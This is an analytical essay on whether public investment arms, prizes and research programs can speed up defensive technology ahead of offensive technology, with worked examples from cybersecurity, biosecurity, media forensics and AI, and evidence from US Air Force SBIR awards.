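# State venture capital as a tool for steering defensive AI technology

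## Differential technology development and the tools states use

Differential technology development is the strategy of trying to make risk-reducing technologies arrive before, or advance faster than, the risk-increasing technologies they offset. A health ministry in effect follows this strategy when it pays for a vaccine against a whole family of viruses because laboratories may soon be able to engineer new members of that family. Supporters of the strategy expect many dangerous technologies to arrive eventually and want the protection to be ready by then.

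Three of the ways governments pay for new technology are relevant here. A government investment arm is a publicly funded body that buys stakes in young companies to serve public aims. A challenge prize pays whoever achieves the best result on a task the funder sets in advance. A research program is a time-limited set of contracts or grants with one technical goal. Some governments and researchers hope these tools can advance protective technology faster than the harmful technology it guards against, including in artificial intelligence.

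### From leaky bans to a choice of order

The idea of differential technology development goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of the ways in which humanity could destroy itself or its prospects. Bostrom thought that probably nobody can prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has too many independent powers and too little surveillance to enforce a ban everywhere. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still does most of the good if most producers obey it, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the natural environment could be fatal to humanity. Governments can, however, influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, above all those that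 reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics as early as possible, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

His list of technologies to speed up also included superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. He acknowledged that it would be dangerous, but argued that humanity would have to face those dangers at some point anyway and that a superintelligence could help with the others. People who work on AI safety still disagree about this argument.

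Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that steering can matter even if every feasible technology eventually gets built, because when an invention arrives, who builds it and under what circumstances still shape its effect on the world. *Differential technological development*, a short compilation of writings on the subject, reproduces the argument. Bostrom also observes that scientists who call it futile to cut research funding almost never call it futile to increase it, though the same reasoning applies to increases, since a subsidy achieves nothing if someone else would have done the work anyway.

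The history of bans gives some support to Bostrom's starting point. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews several centuries of attempts to hold technologies back and finds none that worked completely. Restrictions worked best where a technology needs large, visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do, or where few people want it, as with human reproductive cloning. They worked badly against cheap, portable technologies. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s had little effect because code crosses borders easily. But the order in which technologies arrive often seems accidental. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

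### The example of solar power

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) builds its restatement of the idea on the most familiar case, low-emission energy. Coal and gas power stations emit gases that warm the climate. Solar panels supply electricity without these emissions, so the earlier they become cheap, the less coal and gas the world burns.

Early purchases can make a technology cheaper sooner, as Sandberg shows with solar modules. Their price has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so after *n* doublings a module costs 0.8ⁿ of its original price, or about 11% after ten doublings. The first buyers paid for panels that could not compete with fossil fuels, and their purchases lowered the price for everyone who came later. People kept the effort going through the expensive years because they worried about the supply of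 fossil fuels, and later about pollution and climate.

Solar power is a favorable example, though, because panels replace the source of harm and make money by selling the same electricity to existing customers. A vaccine against a virus that nobody has built yet has no such customers, and neither does much other protective technology. These technologies may never become profitable without a public buyer.

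Sandbrink and colleagues count substitutes such as solar power as only one kind of risk-reducing technology. In practice, they said, the approach requires somebody to foresee what a technology will do and somebody to be able to change when it arrives. They thought both were sometimes possible, and offered the approach as one way among others to think about governing innovation. The version published in *Science and Public Policy* in July 2024, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), made much the same argument but used its title as the name for the approach.

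### d/acc

The version of differential technology development that has reached the technology industry comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) was partly an answer to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants all technology to develop faster. Buterin shared the movement's enthusiasm but thought that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone would not find the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He argued, partly on political grounds, that people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a strong ruler, and he offered Switzerland, with its mountains and weak central government, as the model. He wanted technology to provide similar protection through better air filtering,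 faster vaccines, more secure computers, and tools that help readers spot false claims.

State funding fits this philosophy a little awkwardly. Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group the power to save everyone else, and a public fund lets a few people choose which technologies to support. But a central body can also fund tools that anyone may use, and Buterin credited governments, along with companies and engineers, with making solar panels cheap.

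A year later, Buterin (2025) responded in *d/acc* to the criticism he had found most compelling, which came from people in AI safety. They argued that the world could build these beneficial technologies if it had fifty years, but that it might have only three years until AI matches general human abilities and another three until superintelligence. On that schedule, they said, speeding up beneficial technologies is not enough without also slowing down harmful ones. Buterin largely agreed. For timelines that short, he supported legal liability for harm that AI causes and, if that proved too weak, an ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

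Those are laws and controls, and spending cannot replace them. Bostrom wanted both to slow dangerous technologies and to speed up protective ones. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, in a short history of these ideas, describes d/acc as leaning toward the second. Investment arms, prizes and research programs can only speed technologies up. Sandberg thought speeding up protective technologies deserved more attention, because a single willing funder may be enough to get one started, while keeping a dangerous technology out of the world requires every capable party to hold back. Private money has already followed Buterin's lead. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, the start-up investor Entrepreneur First opened a "defensive acceleration" program that pays founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

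### Three ways to pay for the same thing

An example can show how the public tools differ. Many organizations lag in computer security because they run old software and are slow to fix it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) proposes that government invest in technology that protects these organizations with little effort on their part, or that lets outside suppliers patch their systems faster. Suppose a government agrees and wants software that finds and repairs flaws automatically.

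An investment arm would look for a start-up that already works on this and buy a stake in it. It invests before anyone knows whether the product works, and if the company fails, it loses its stake along with its private co-investors. In-Q-Tel, which the CIA set up in 1999 as an independent non-profit, typically pays $250,000 to $500,000 for shares alone, or $500,000 to $3 million if the company also agrees to develop its product for national-security users. In return it gets a small holding and an observer on the board, but no control. It steers technology by choosing which companies to invest in and what work to pay them for. Sharing the cost with private investors saves public money, but it limits the choice to companies from which those investors expect a profit.

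A prize funder would publish a task and a scoring rule instead of choosing a company. For example, it could give teams flawed software and award the prize to the team whose system repairs the most flaws by a given date. The AI Cyber Challenge, an American contest, took broadly this form. Challenge Works (2026), an organization that designs prizes, stresses that the funder pays only for success and leaves the method open. The entrants carry the risk. Teams spent more than $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, and the losing teams got none of the prize money. This arrangement is better for the funder than for society, since rival teams may duplicate each other's work and keep their findings secret.

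In a prize competition, the scoring rule determines what teams work toward. A funder can reward speed by paying the first team to reach a fixed mark, or quality by paying the best team at a deadline, though the second is harder to judge. The prize gives teams little reason to work on anything the rule leaves out, such as whether an understaffed hospital could run the winning system.

A research program starts from a technical goal, often one that nobody yet knows how to reach. At DARPA, the US military's research agency, a program manager defines the challenges and milestones and leads the work, usually staying less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers* page. For the software in question, the manager might hire several universities and companies to try different approaches. The agency pays through contracts and grants while the work goes on, so the public bears most of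 the risk and loses the money if every approach fails. In return, the manager can set intermediate goals that no investor would pay for. Programs last three to five years on average. Because the agency then moves its resources to other priorities and the managers typically leave, according to DARPA's *Our Research* page, someone else has to turn the prototype into something people use.

In a 1983 comparison summarized by Challenge Works, the economist Brian Wright found that the best choice among patents, prizes and research contracts depends on how much the funder knows compared with the inventor. Prizes work better than patents when the funder has a good idea of both the cost of the research and the value of the result. But that value is hard for anyone to judge when the result is protection against attacks that have not happened yet.

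### Defensive is not the same as defense

DARPA belongs to the military and In-Q-Tel grew out of an intelligence agency, so the words "defensive" and "defense" are easy to confuse here. A defensive technology is one that, on balance, helps those who protect people or systems more than those who attack them, while "defense" means military. A seat belt is a defensive technology with no connection to armies, whereas a stealth bomber is defense technology designed to evade radar and drop bombs. A soldier's gas mask is both, but a large defense budget is not evidence of large spending on protection. An account of the agency's work in *The DARPA Model* acknowledges that many DARPA technologies have civilian uses and adds that all of the work is "anchored to our defense mission". Buterin was uneasy about enthusiasm for military technology because he thought it meant trusting one country's government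 to be in the right, now and in the future.

### The case in five premises

The case for steering technology with public money needs more than foresight and the power to influence timing, the two requirements that Sandbrink and colleagues named. Those would be enough if the funder were perfectly wise and everyone used its products, but funders have other aims and users may ignore what they get. The full argument has five premises, all of which must hold. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The following sections test the premises on cybersecurity, biosecurity, media forensics and verification technology, and then on AI.

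1. It is possible to sort technologies by whether they help defenders more than attackers. The sorting has to happen early enough to guide spending, and experts have got it badly wrong. In the 1960s, as Sandberg recounts, Soviet military censors saw no reason to hold back Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber.

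2. Public money changes what gets built, or when. Economists call this additionality: the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the money. The atomic bomb and the moon landing probably came a decade or more early because the United States paid for them, but Sandberg thinks them bad examples, since each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

3. Public funders choose the defensive options. The same stake, prize or contract that speeds up protection could speed up a weapon, or simply go to whatever looks most likely to sell.

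4. People use the results, and the results gain on offense. How much they must gain depends on the ambition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive technology as the main answer to catastrophic risks from AI, because protection would then have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, while allowing that it may avert some risks. The premise here asks for less, namely that protection in a given field improves relative to attack.

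5. What held in earlier fields will hold for AI. Speed is the obvious worry. If AI systems take over much of the research that produces better AI, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), offensive capabilities could arrive before the means to counter them, while the institutions that have to respond may not speed up to match. The three years that Buterin's critics allowed for the arrival of human-level AI would be over before the average DARPA program had finished.

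## What makes a technology defensive, and what counts as a lead over offense

Under premise 1, a public funder must be able to recognize protective technology early enough to pay for it. The funder can start by asking how a technology affects a danger. In a summary of their 2022 paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues call a technology risk-increasing if it does gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce such risks.

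### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

A safety technology changes a dangerous technology so that it does less harm. Sandberg gives the example of equipment that captures carbon dioxide from a fossil-fuel power station. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous technology unchanged and reduces its harm in another way. Seat belts, for instance, make a crash less deadly without making cars slower or lighter. A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

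These categories overlap, since a car maker could equally call a seat belt a modification of the car. They still help a funder see whose cooperation a technology needs. A safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever operates the dangerous one. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks against unauthorized use. According to Sandberg, resentment in the military delayed the locks for many years, and someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A substitute needs customers who are willing to switch, and it does nothing about people who want the harm itself, such as a terrorist who wants a dangerous pathogen. Defensive technologies can work against people who refuse to cooperate, so they matter most where the danger is a deliberate attack.

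In the broader sense, a technology is defensive if on balance it favors protection over attack, so a lock on a nuclear weapon is defensive too. This sense matters more for public spending, because a funder who wants to reduce a risk has little reason to care whether the solution modifies the dangerous technology or leaves it alone.

Verification technology, which lets one party check another's claims, fits the three categories less neatly. Sandberg classes compliance-monitoring tools as safety technologies, but an instrument that detects nuclear tests does not modify the bomb. It helps rival states accept a test ban by making their promises to comply more credible. A tool that checks whether a photo is real is closer to a defensive technology, since it protects the viewer without changing the forger's software. Both tools protect people only if someone acts on the result, for example by rejecting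 the photo or confronting the state that broke the treaty.

### Judging a technology in advance

A funder can know the categories and still not know which one a new invention will fall into. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible, Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. Sandberg tells this story alongside that of the Soviet censors who allowed the theory behind stealth aircraft to be published. He concludes that such forecasts are often unreliable, but some are easy. For example, solar power is fairly obviously good on balance, and a new long-lived poison is fairly obviously bad.

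Forecasting is easier, he argues, when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions. It is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, so people can extrapolate from earlier versions, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Forecasting is hardest for general-purpose technologies and for those whose effects are mostly indirect. People still disagree, for example, about whether the internet is good on balance.

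Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is one of Sandberg's clearer cases of defensive technology. A powerful quantum computer could break encryption that people rely on today, and the replacement does not help anyone build such a computer. Criminals can use the new encryption to keep secrets, but they can already do that with the old kind. A funder can therefore be fairly confident about the effect of this work before paying for it. Software that searches for security flaws is much harder to judge, because attackers and defenders can both use the flaws it finds.

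### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Even a correct judgment about which side has the advantage can go out of date, because the advantage may shift as both sides spend more. Scholars of international relations often describe the offense-defense balance as a ratio, such as 3 to 1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that such a ratio assumes $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which may be false. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an army can walk around the half wall. In 1940 Germany exploited France's failure to extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier. Cost was a significant reason for the gap, and Garfinkel and Dafoe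 think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Their model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, of which an attacker finds *A* and a defender finds *D*, each searching at random. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is 1 − *D*/*N*. The attacker can therefore expect to hold *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) flaws that the defender does not know about, which security specialists call zero days. Neither side can find more than *N*, however hard it searches. With ten flaws in the system, the formula gives these results:

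| Defender's effort (flaws found) | Expected zero days if the attacker's effort is equal | Expected zero days if the attacker's effort is double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds stays useful and extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, the number known only to the attacker begins to shrink. An attacker who searches twice as hard has more usable flaws along the way but still ends up with none. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall in a model of a ground invasion, where adding troops closes the gaps in a thin defensive line.

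They identified four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there. At some level of spending, defenders must be able to protect every point fully. At some lower level, there must be gaps that an attacker can use. And the attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point, and otherwise fail.

A warship that defends itself with interceptor missiles probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with an 80% chance of hitting it. If the enemy fires 10 missiles, about 2 get through, and if both sides fire ten times as many, about 20 do, so more spending by both sides keeps helping the attacker. The trend would reverse only if the ship could pack the air so densely with interceptors that no missile could get past. Garfinkel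 and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

A funder cannot assume that adding resources to both sides of a contest will eventually favor defense. The outcome depends on whether defenders can cover everything an attacker might try. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks, and tricks such as phishing that target people instead of software, to later work.

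### How many flaws defenders have to fix

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better tools for finding software flaws have the same effect as more effort by both sides. They thought the short-run effect of automation was unclear. It might act like added effort in the range where more effort by both sides favors attackers, but automated tools might also overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would favor defenders. In the long run, they expected defenders to win if their tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

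AI may now be bringing that point closer. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled labor used to limit attackers and defenders to searching small, separate parts of the world's software, whereas AI can search nearly all of it. Chauvin's best guess is that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. One reason for this guess is that severe flaws are often easy to spot once somebody looks, though Chauvin stresses that such numbers are hard to estimate. If the guess is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in those programs.

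Even 80% may still not be enough. Suppose an attacker knows of ten flaws, any one of which is enough to break in, and the defender has independently fixed each of them with probability *p*. The chance that the defender has fixed all ten is *p*¹⁰, so the chance that at least one still works is 1 − *p*¹⁰. That is 89% if *p* is 0.80, 40% if it is 0.95, and 10% if it is 0.99.

Most of the benefit therefore comes as *p* approaches 1. Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.80 reduces the expected number of working flaws from five to two, but reduces the chance of a break-in only from 99.9% to 89%. A program that achieved this would have done most of the repair work but only slightly reduced the number of successful attacks. Against a better-resourced attacker who holds a hundred flaws instead of ten, fixing 99% still leaves a 63% chance that at least one works.

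These figures may be too pessimistic for the defender because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker's discoveries are unrelated to the defender's. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who run the same AI model on the same program to find many of the same flaws. In that case *p*, the chance that the defender has fixed a flaw the attacker holds, would be higher than the share of all flaws that the defender has fixed. The second assumption is that the attacker needs only one working flaw. If the attacker had to get through three separate layers of protection, each with its own ten flaws, the chances of success would fall from 89%, 40% and 10% to about 71%, 6% and 0.1%. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage, including that they need only one success, and nine that defenders do,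 including that attackers must penetrate every defense. Each of these two claims is true of some systems.

The figures are also too hopeful because they are based on the assumption that known flaws get fixed. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and anyone who has not installed it becomes an easier target. Many industrial machines and household devices rarely or never receive repairs. According to Chauvin, about 4,000 newly published flaws received a "critical" rating in 2025, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers actually use. Chauvin thinks the gap exists mostly because attackers have lacked the time to exploit the rest, and that AI will give them that time. The security specialist Bruce Schneier is more optimistic. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, he writes that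 if defensive AI systems share what they find, one discovery can quickly protect everyone who uses the affected program. That is plausible for a phone that updates itself overnight, but much less so for a water plant that cannot risk an update that breaks its pumps, where *p* may stay low however many flaws researchers find.

### Measuring a lead in months

A funder does not have to settle whether attackers or defenders are ahead overall. Lohn notes that the "balance" can refer to how likely attacks are, how much each side spends, how much damage results, how easily one state can threaten another, or how much trouble security causes, such as having to remember many passwords. Published estimates of what offensive operations cost differ by a factor of up to a million. Lohn concludes that it is more useful to ask which way a change pushes the balance.

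One way to measure how a program changes the defenders' lead is to take the number of months by which it brings forward defenders' use of a tool and subtract the number of months by which it brings forward attackers' use, both compared with what would have happened without the program.

Suppose a public program produces a better flaw-finding tool, and defenders start using it 5 months earlier than they otherwise would (all numbers here are invented). If the program releases the tool openly, attackers might get it 12 months earlier. The defenders' lead then changes by 5 − 12 = −7 months, so they are worse off despite getting the tool sooner. If the program gives the tool to defenders first, attackers might still gain 3 months through leaks and by studying the repairs that defenders publish, and the lead then changes by 5 − 3 = +2 months.

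Open release of an AI security tool could speed up attackers more than defenders, even though both can download it on the same day. A defender such as a hospital has to check that the tool will not disrupt its equipment, which a criminal does not need to do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes this asymmetry. Because there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, defenders find it difficult to adopt them in critical sectors where reliability is essential.

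Because of this asymmetry, a funder may also be able to improve the lead without inventing anything. If public money paid for a trusted testing procedure that let hospitals adopt the openly released tool 14 months earlier instead of 5, the change in the lead would be 14 − 12 = +2 months, the same as for restricted release.

Defenders can still be behind attackers when this number is positive. If attackers would have had the tool 6 months before defenders without the program, a gain of 2 months leaves defenders 4 months behind. Some defenders can also lose time even when the average is positive. Suppose the restricted release reaches large banks 5 months early and small hospitals no earlier, while attackers get the tool 3 months early. The banks gain 2 months, and the hospitals lose 3. A funder would also have to consider how much harm each month prevents, because a month's head start on a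 flaw in every phone matters more than a year's head start on a flaw in an obsolete printer. This harm is usually harder to estimate than the number of months gained.

### Three hard cases

Where a flaw-finding tool falls in the typology depends on what the rest of the system does with the flaws. If the tool also writes and tests repairs, it saves defenders the work that usually takes them longest. A tool that writes working attacks mainly helps attackers, but Chauvin points out that a harmless demonstration of an attack lets software maintainers quickly confirm that a reported flaw is real, a check that takes up much of their time. Defenders also have some natural advantages, such as when the owner of a private program can give the tool source code that an outsider often has to work without. A funder can build on these differences, as the AI Cyber Challenge did by giving points for repairs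 as well as discoveries. Releasing the tool to defenders first then gives them time to install the repairs, if they are able to.

Research that characterizes dangerous pathogens can show which changes would make a virus spread more easily. Scientists can then watch for those changes in nature and prepare vaccines, but the same findings could guide someone who wants to make the virus spread. The timing favors attackers, because they can use a published finding immediately, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop. Nobody can withdraw the finding once it is published. Sandberg notes that experts disagree about whether research that makes pathogens more dangerous is worth the risk. He suggests speeding up vaccines against the whole class of pathogens under study and building weak points into the altered ones.

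Biological software raises the same problem. Bengio and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguard. Some protection avoids the problem because it does not depend on knowing the pathogen. Bengio and colleagues list cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses as ways to reduce biological risk, and an attacker would learn very little from either. Both also come closer to the full coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument requires, since no government could prepare a separate vaccine for every pathogen that someone might design. So a funder could reasonably treat air filters as defensive from the start but judge each pathogen study on its own.

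A fake-image detector scores how likely an image is to be fake. A forger who can run the detector freely can produce many images, keep the ones it misses, and train the image generator to make more like them. How much the detector helps forgers depends on what access they have. A copy that anyone can download allows unlimited practice. A service that returns only "real" or "fake", limits the number of queries and requires an account allows much less practice, but it also reaches fewer readers and is harder for outside researchers to test. Benchmarks usually test a detector on fakes that nobody has tuned against it, so a high score doesn't show how well it would catch fakes made to evade it.

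Digital signatures avoid this particular problem. A camera can attach a signature to a photo using a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Being able to check signatures does not help a forger produce one. Here the designers have separated the ability to verify from the ability to forge, which the designer of a detector cannot fully do. (A signature is no help with the many genuine photos that lack one.)

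### Does the label belong to the technology or to its use?

Given cases like these, one might object that no technology is defensive in itself and that only its uses can be defensive. A gas mask protects a soldier from poison gas, but it also protects the soldier who releases the gas. A missile shield could make its owner more willing to attack, because it weakens the other side's ability to retaliate. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of a very strict definition, under which a defensive technology would be one that works only when used for defense. Hardly any technology would meet that definition. If the objection is right, a government that funds "defensive technology" is simply funding technology, and premise 1 fails.

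AI strengthens the objection. Bengio and colleagues report that many of the methods needed for strong cyber defense, including automated flaw finding, also underlie attackers' tools. They describe a dilemma for governments, since broad restrictions on these methods would slow defenders, while free circulation would spread offensive capabilities. A few years of progress in AI security research could therefore help attackers as well as defenders, even if every researcher meant to help only defenders.

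Both sides can use a technology without benefiting equally, and a funder needs only an unequal benefit. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the net advantage of AI security tools differs from tool to tool and that people can influence it through decisions about research, development and deployment. Bengio and colleagues likewise think the balance depends partly on who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards apply to deployment.

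Release terms are the most direct of these influences. Some AI developers already restrict certain cybersecurity and biology products to organizations they have vetted. Price also matters, but a high price would exclude small hospitals along with teenage hackers, and it wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service. Giving vetted defenders a free license works better than charging everyone the same price, whether high or low. Design can favor defenders even after the technology is public, as digital signatures show.

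These measures have limits. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot take them back, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove many safeguards from such models and run them where nobody is watching. Under restricted release, someone must decide who counts as a defender, and that person may be slow, wrong or biased toward organizations that are already well protected. *Tipping the Scales* is also rather optimistic about measuring a tool's net advantage. Bengio and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because better detection could explain part of the recorded rise. If the effect of AI as a whole is that hard to measure, the effect of one publicly funded tool will often be undetectable.

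Premise 1 is therefore defensible in a weaker form. A funder can classify some technologies as defensive by type, such as air filters and quantum-resistant encryption. For most dual-use work, it has to judge a project together with the terms of its release, and should expect to be wrong some of the time about whether the project helps defenders or attackers more. It also needs the power to set those terms. An agency can write them into a research contract, and a prize funder can make them a condition of entry. An investment arm with only a small stake has less say over who buys the product, so it depends more on choosing companies that already want to sell to defenders.

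## Whether public money changes what gets built

A government can correctly identify a defensive technology and still waste money on it. If private investors would have funded the same tool in the same year, the public money changes only who pays. Premise 2 requires additionality, which means that the public money itself must make a difference.

Success stories are hard to interpret because nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. In an invented example, a fund backs 100 start-ups, and 40 of them have a product on sale three years later. If the fund chose promising companies, 30 of those 40 might have done so without its money, which would then have added only 10 products. The money may also have helped the other 30 companies finish sooner, which matters for a strategy that is largely about timing.

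Public money can change the amount of innovation, its direction, or both. A program that doubles all research in a field increases the amount without changing the direction. Differential technology development depends on changing the direction, but most of the evidence is about the amount.

### Why markets may underfund protection

Many of the benefits of protection go to people who do not pay for it. When criminals take over a company's computers and use them to attack others, the company may barely notice. Suppose a security tool costs the company $100 a year, saves it $60 and saves other people $80. Society gains $140 for $100, but the company loses $40. A developer who expects few sales will not build the tool. Vaccines have the same problem, since a vaccinated person also protects the people they would have infected.

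Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, also give the standard argument about knowledge spillovers, that what a start-up learns spreads to the rest of the economy, so its investors collect only part of the value. This is a reason to subsidize innovation in general, including innovation that helps attackers. The case for favoring protective technology rests more on its benefits to people other than the user.

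Buyers also find it hard to judge whether protection works. A year without a break-in may mean that the security software is good or that nobody attacked. Suppose half the products on sale are worth $100 to a buyer and half are worth $20. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $60, the average. If a good product costs $70 to make, its makers leave the market and only bad products remain. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 with the example of used cars. Where this is the main problem, a public testing laboratory might help more than a subsidy, because a subsidy would also go to the makers of bad products.

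These arguments explain why a market might spend too little on protection, but they don't show that it does so in any given field. Brown and Singh (2024), in *Why Venture Capital Is Indispensable for U.S. Industrial Strategy*, write that as much as 90% of venture capital goes to software, and conclude that AI and cybersecurity will be well funded. They want the US government to concentrate on attracting private money to hardware and other capital-intensive fields. (Brown is a partner at a venture capital firm.) If they are right, a cybersecurity start-up is more likely to get funded without public money than a company that makes a new kind of air filter. But even if cybersecurity is well funded overall, investors may compete to fund software for banks while nobody builds anything for the customers who can least afford protection, such as small water plants.

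### How a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect

Economists use the term directed technical change for the idea that profit determines which fields researchers work in, as well as how much research they do. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous applied it to clean and dirty energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In a much simplified form, researchers choose the protective field when

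*R*ₚ + *s* > *R*ₒ

where *R*ₚ is the expected return on protective research (the chance of success times the profit from success), *R*ₒ is the expected return on other research, and *s* is the subsidy.

The subsidy can have a lasting effect because researchers build on earlier work. Suppose the return is 6 in the protective field and 10 in another field, and the return in the protective field grows by 20% in each year that researchers work there. A subsidy of 5 draws them in, since 6 + 5 is more than 10. The unsubsidized return then rises to 7.2 after one year, 8.6 after two and 10.4 after three. The government can then stop paying and the researchers will stay, but if it stops after two years, they will go back to the other field.

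In the original model, a temporary subsidy can prevent environmental disaster only if clean energy is a close enough substitute for dirty energy. When it is, clean energy takes customers from dirty energy as it improves, and the larger market attracts more research.

Much protective technology, such as a vaccine against a virus that nobody has built yet, is not a substitute for anything and has few customers. The return may therefore stay at 6 however much scientists learn, in which case they will leave when the subsidy ends. A subsidy for such technology has a lasting effect only if someone keeps buying the product, and that buyer will usually be a government. Computer security is in a better position because attacks create demand for it, although often only after the damage is done.

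### Broad and narrow calls for ideas

The US Air Force provides some of the best evidence on whether public money leads to work that would not have happened otherwise. It gives research awards to small companies under the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. Three evaluators score each application, and the highest-scoring companies win until the money runs out. A company just above the cutoff probably differs little from one just below it. Economists can therefore compare what happens to them afterwards, using a method called regression discontinuity design that comes close to an experiment.

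Howell, Rathje (who worked for the Air Force) and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, applied it to 2,283 companies that entered between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. From 2018 the Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side, with the same review process. In "Conventional" competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a durable coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In "Open" competitions, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. An Open award was worth about $50,000 over three months, and a Conventional award $150,000 over nine.

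The smaller awards had the larger effects:

| Outcome after the competition | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | None detected |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | None detected |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Possibly negative |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | None detected |
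| Another SBIR award | None detected | Large increase, on weak evidence |

At $50,000 per award, an increase of 11.4 percentage points means the program spent about $440,000 for each additional company that won a military contract. This excludes the follow-up awards of $300,000 to $2 million that some winners received. Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning these larger awards, though the prospect of one may have made the first award more valuable. The estimates are imprecise, but they held up under many checks. Conventional awards had no positive effect on contracts, investment or patents in 2003–2016 either, before Open competitions existed.

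The effect of winning an Open award was not concentrated among young or small firms. It also appeared among 507 companies that had previously applied to Conventional competitions, raising their chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. These findings are evidence against attributing the result to the kinds of companies that Open competitions attracted, which were younger and more often from places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues favor the explanation that companies brought the Air Force technologies it did not know it could use, and could then show investors that a very large customer was interested.

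A precise specification is the most direct way to tell companies what to build, but here it mainly produced companies that were good at winning more SBIR awards. The Open competitions worked better because the funder gave up most of its control over what companies proposed, which is awkward for anyone who wants to steer technology.

A funder may be able to keep some control by specifying a problem and leaving the solution open. Among the Conventional competitions, those with broader topics increased patenting more than those with narrow ones. The US Department of Energy uses topics that cover a whole area, such as solar hardware and software, and an earlier study by Howell found strong positive effects from its awards. An agency could ask for ways to keep a hospital running during a cyberattack without saying whether it wants backup systems, better monitoring or something else. Companies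 would probably welcome this. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023) and found that they preferred flexible contracts, which they could revise during the work, to fixed requirements.

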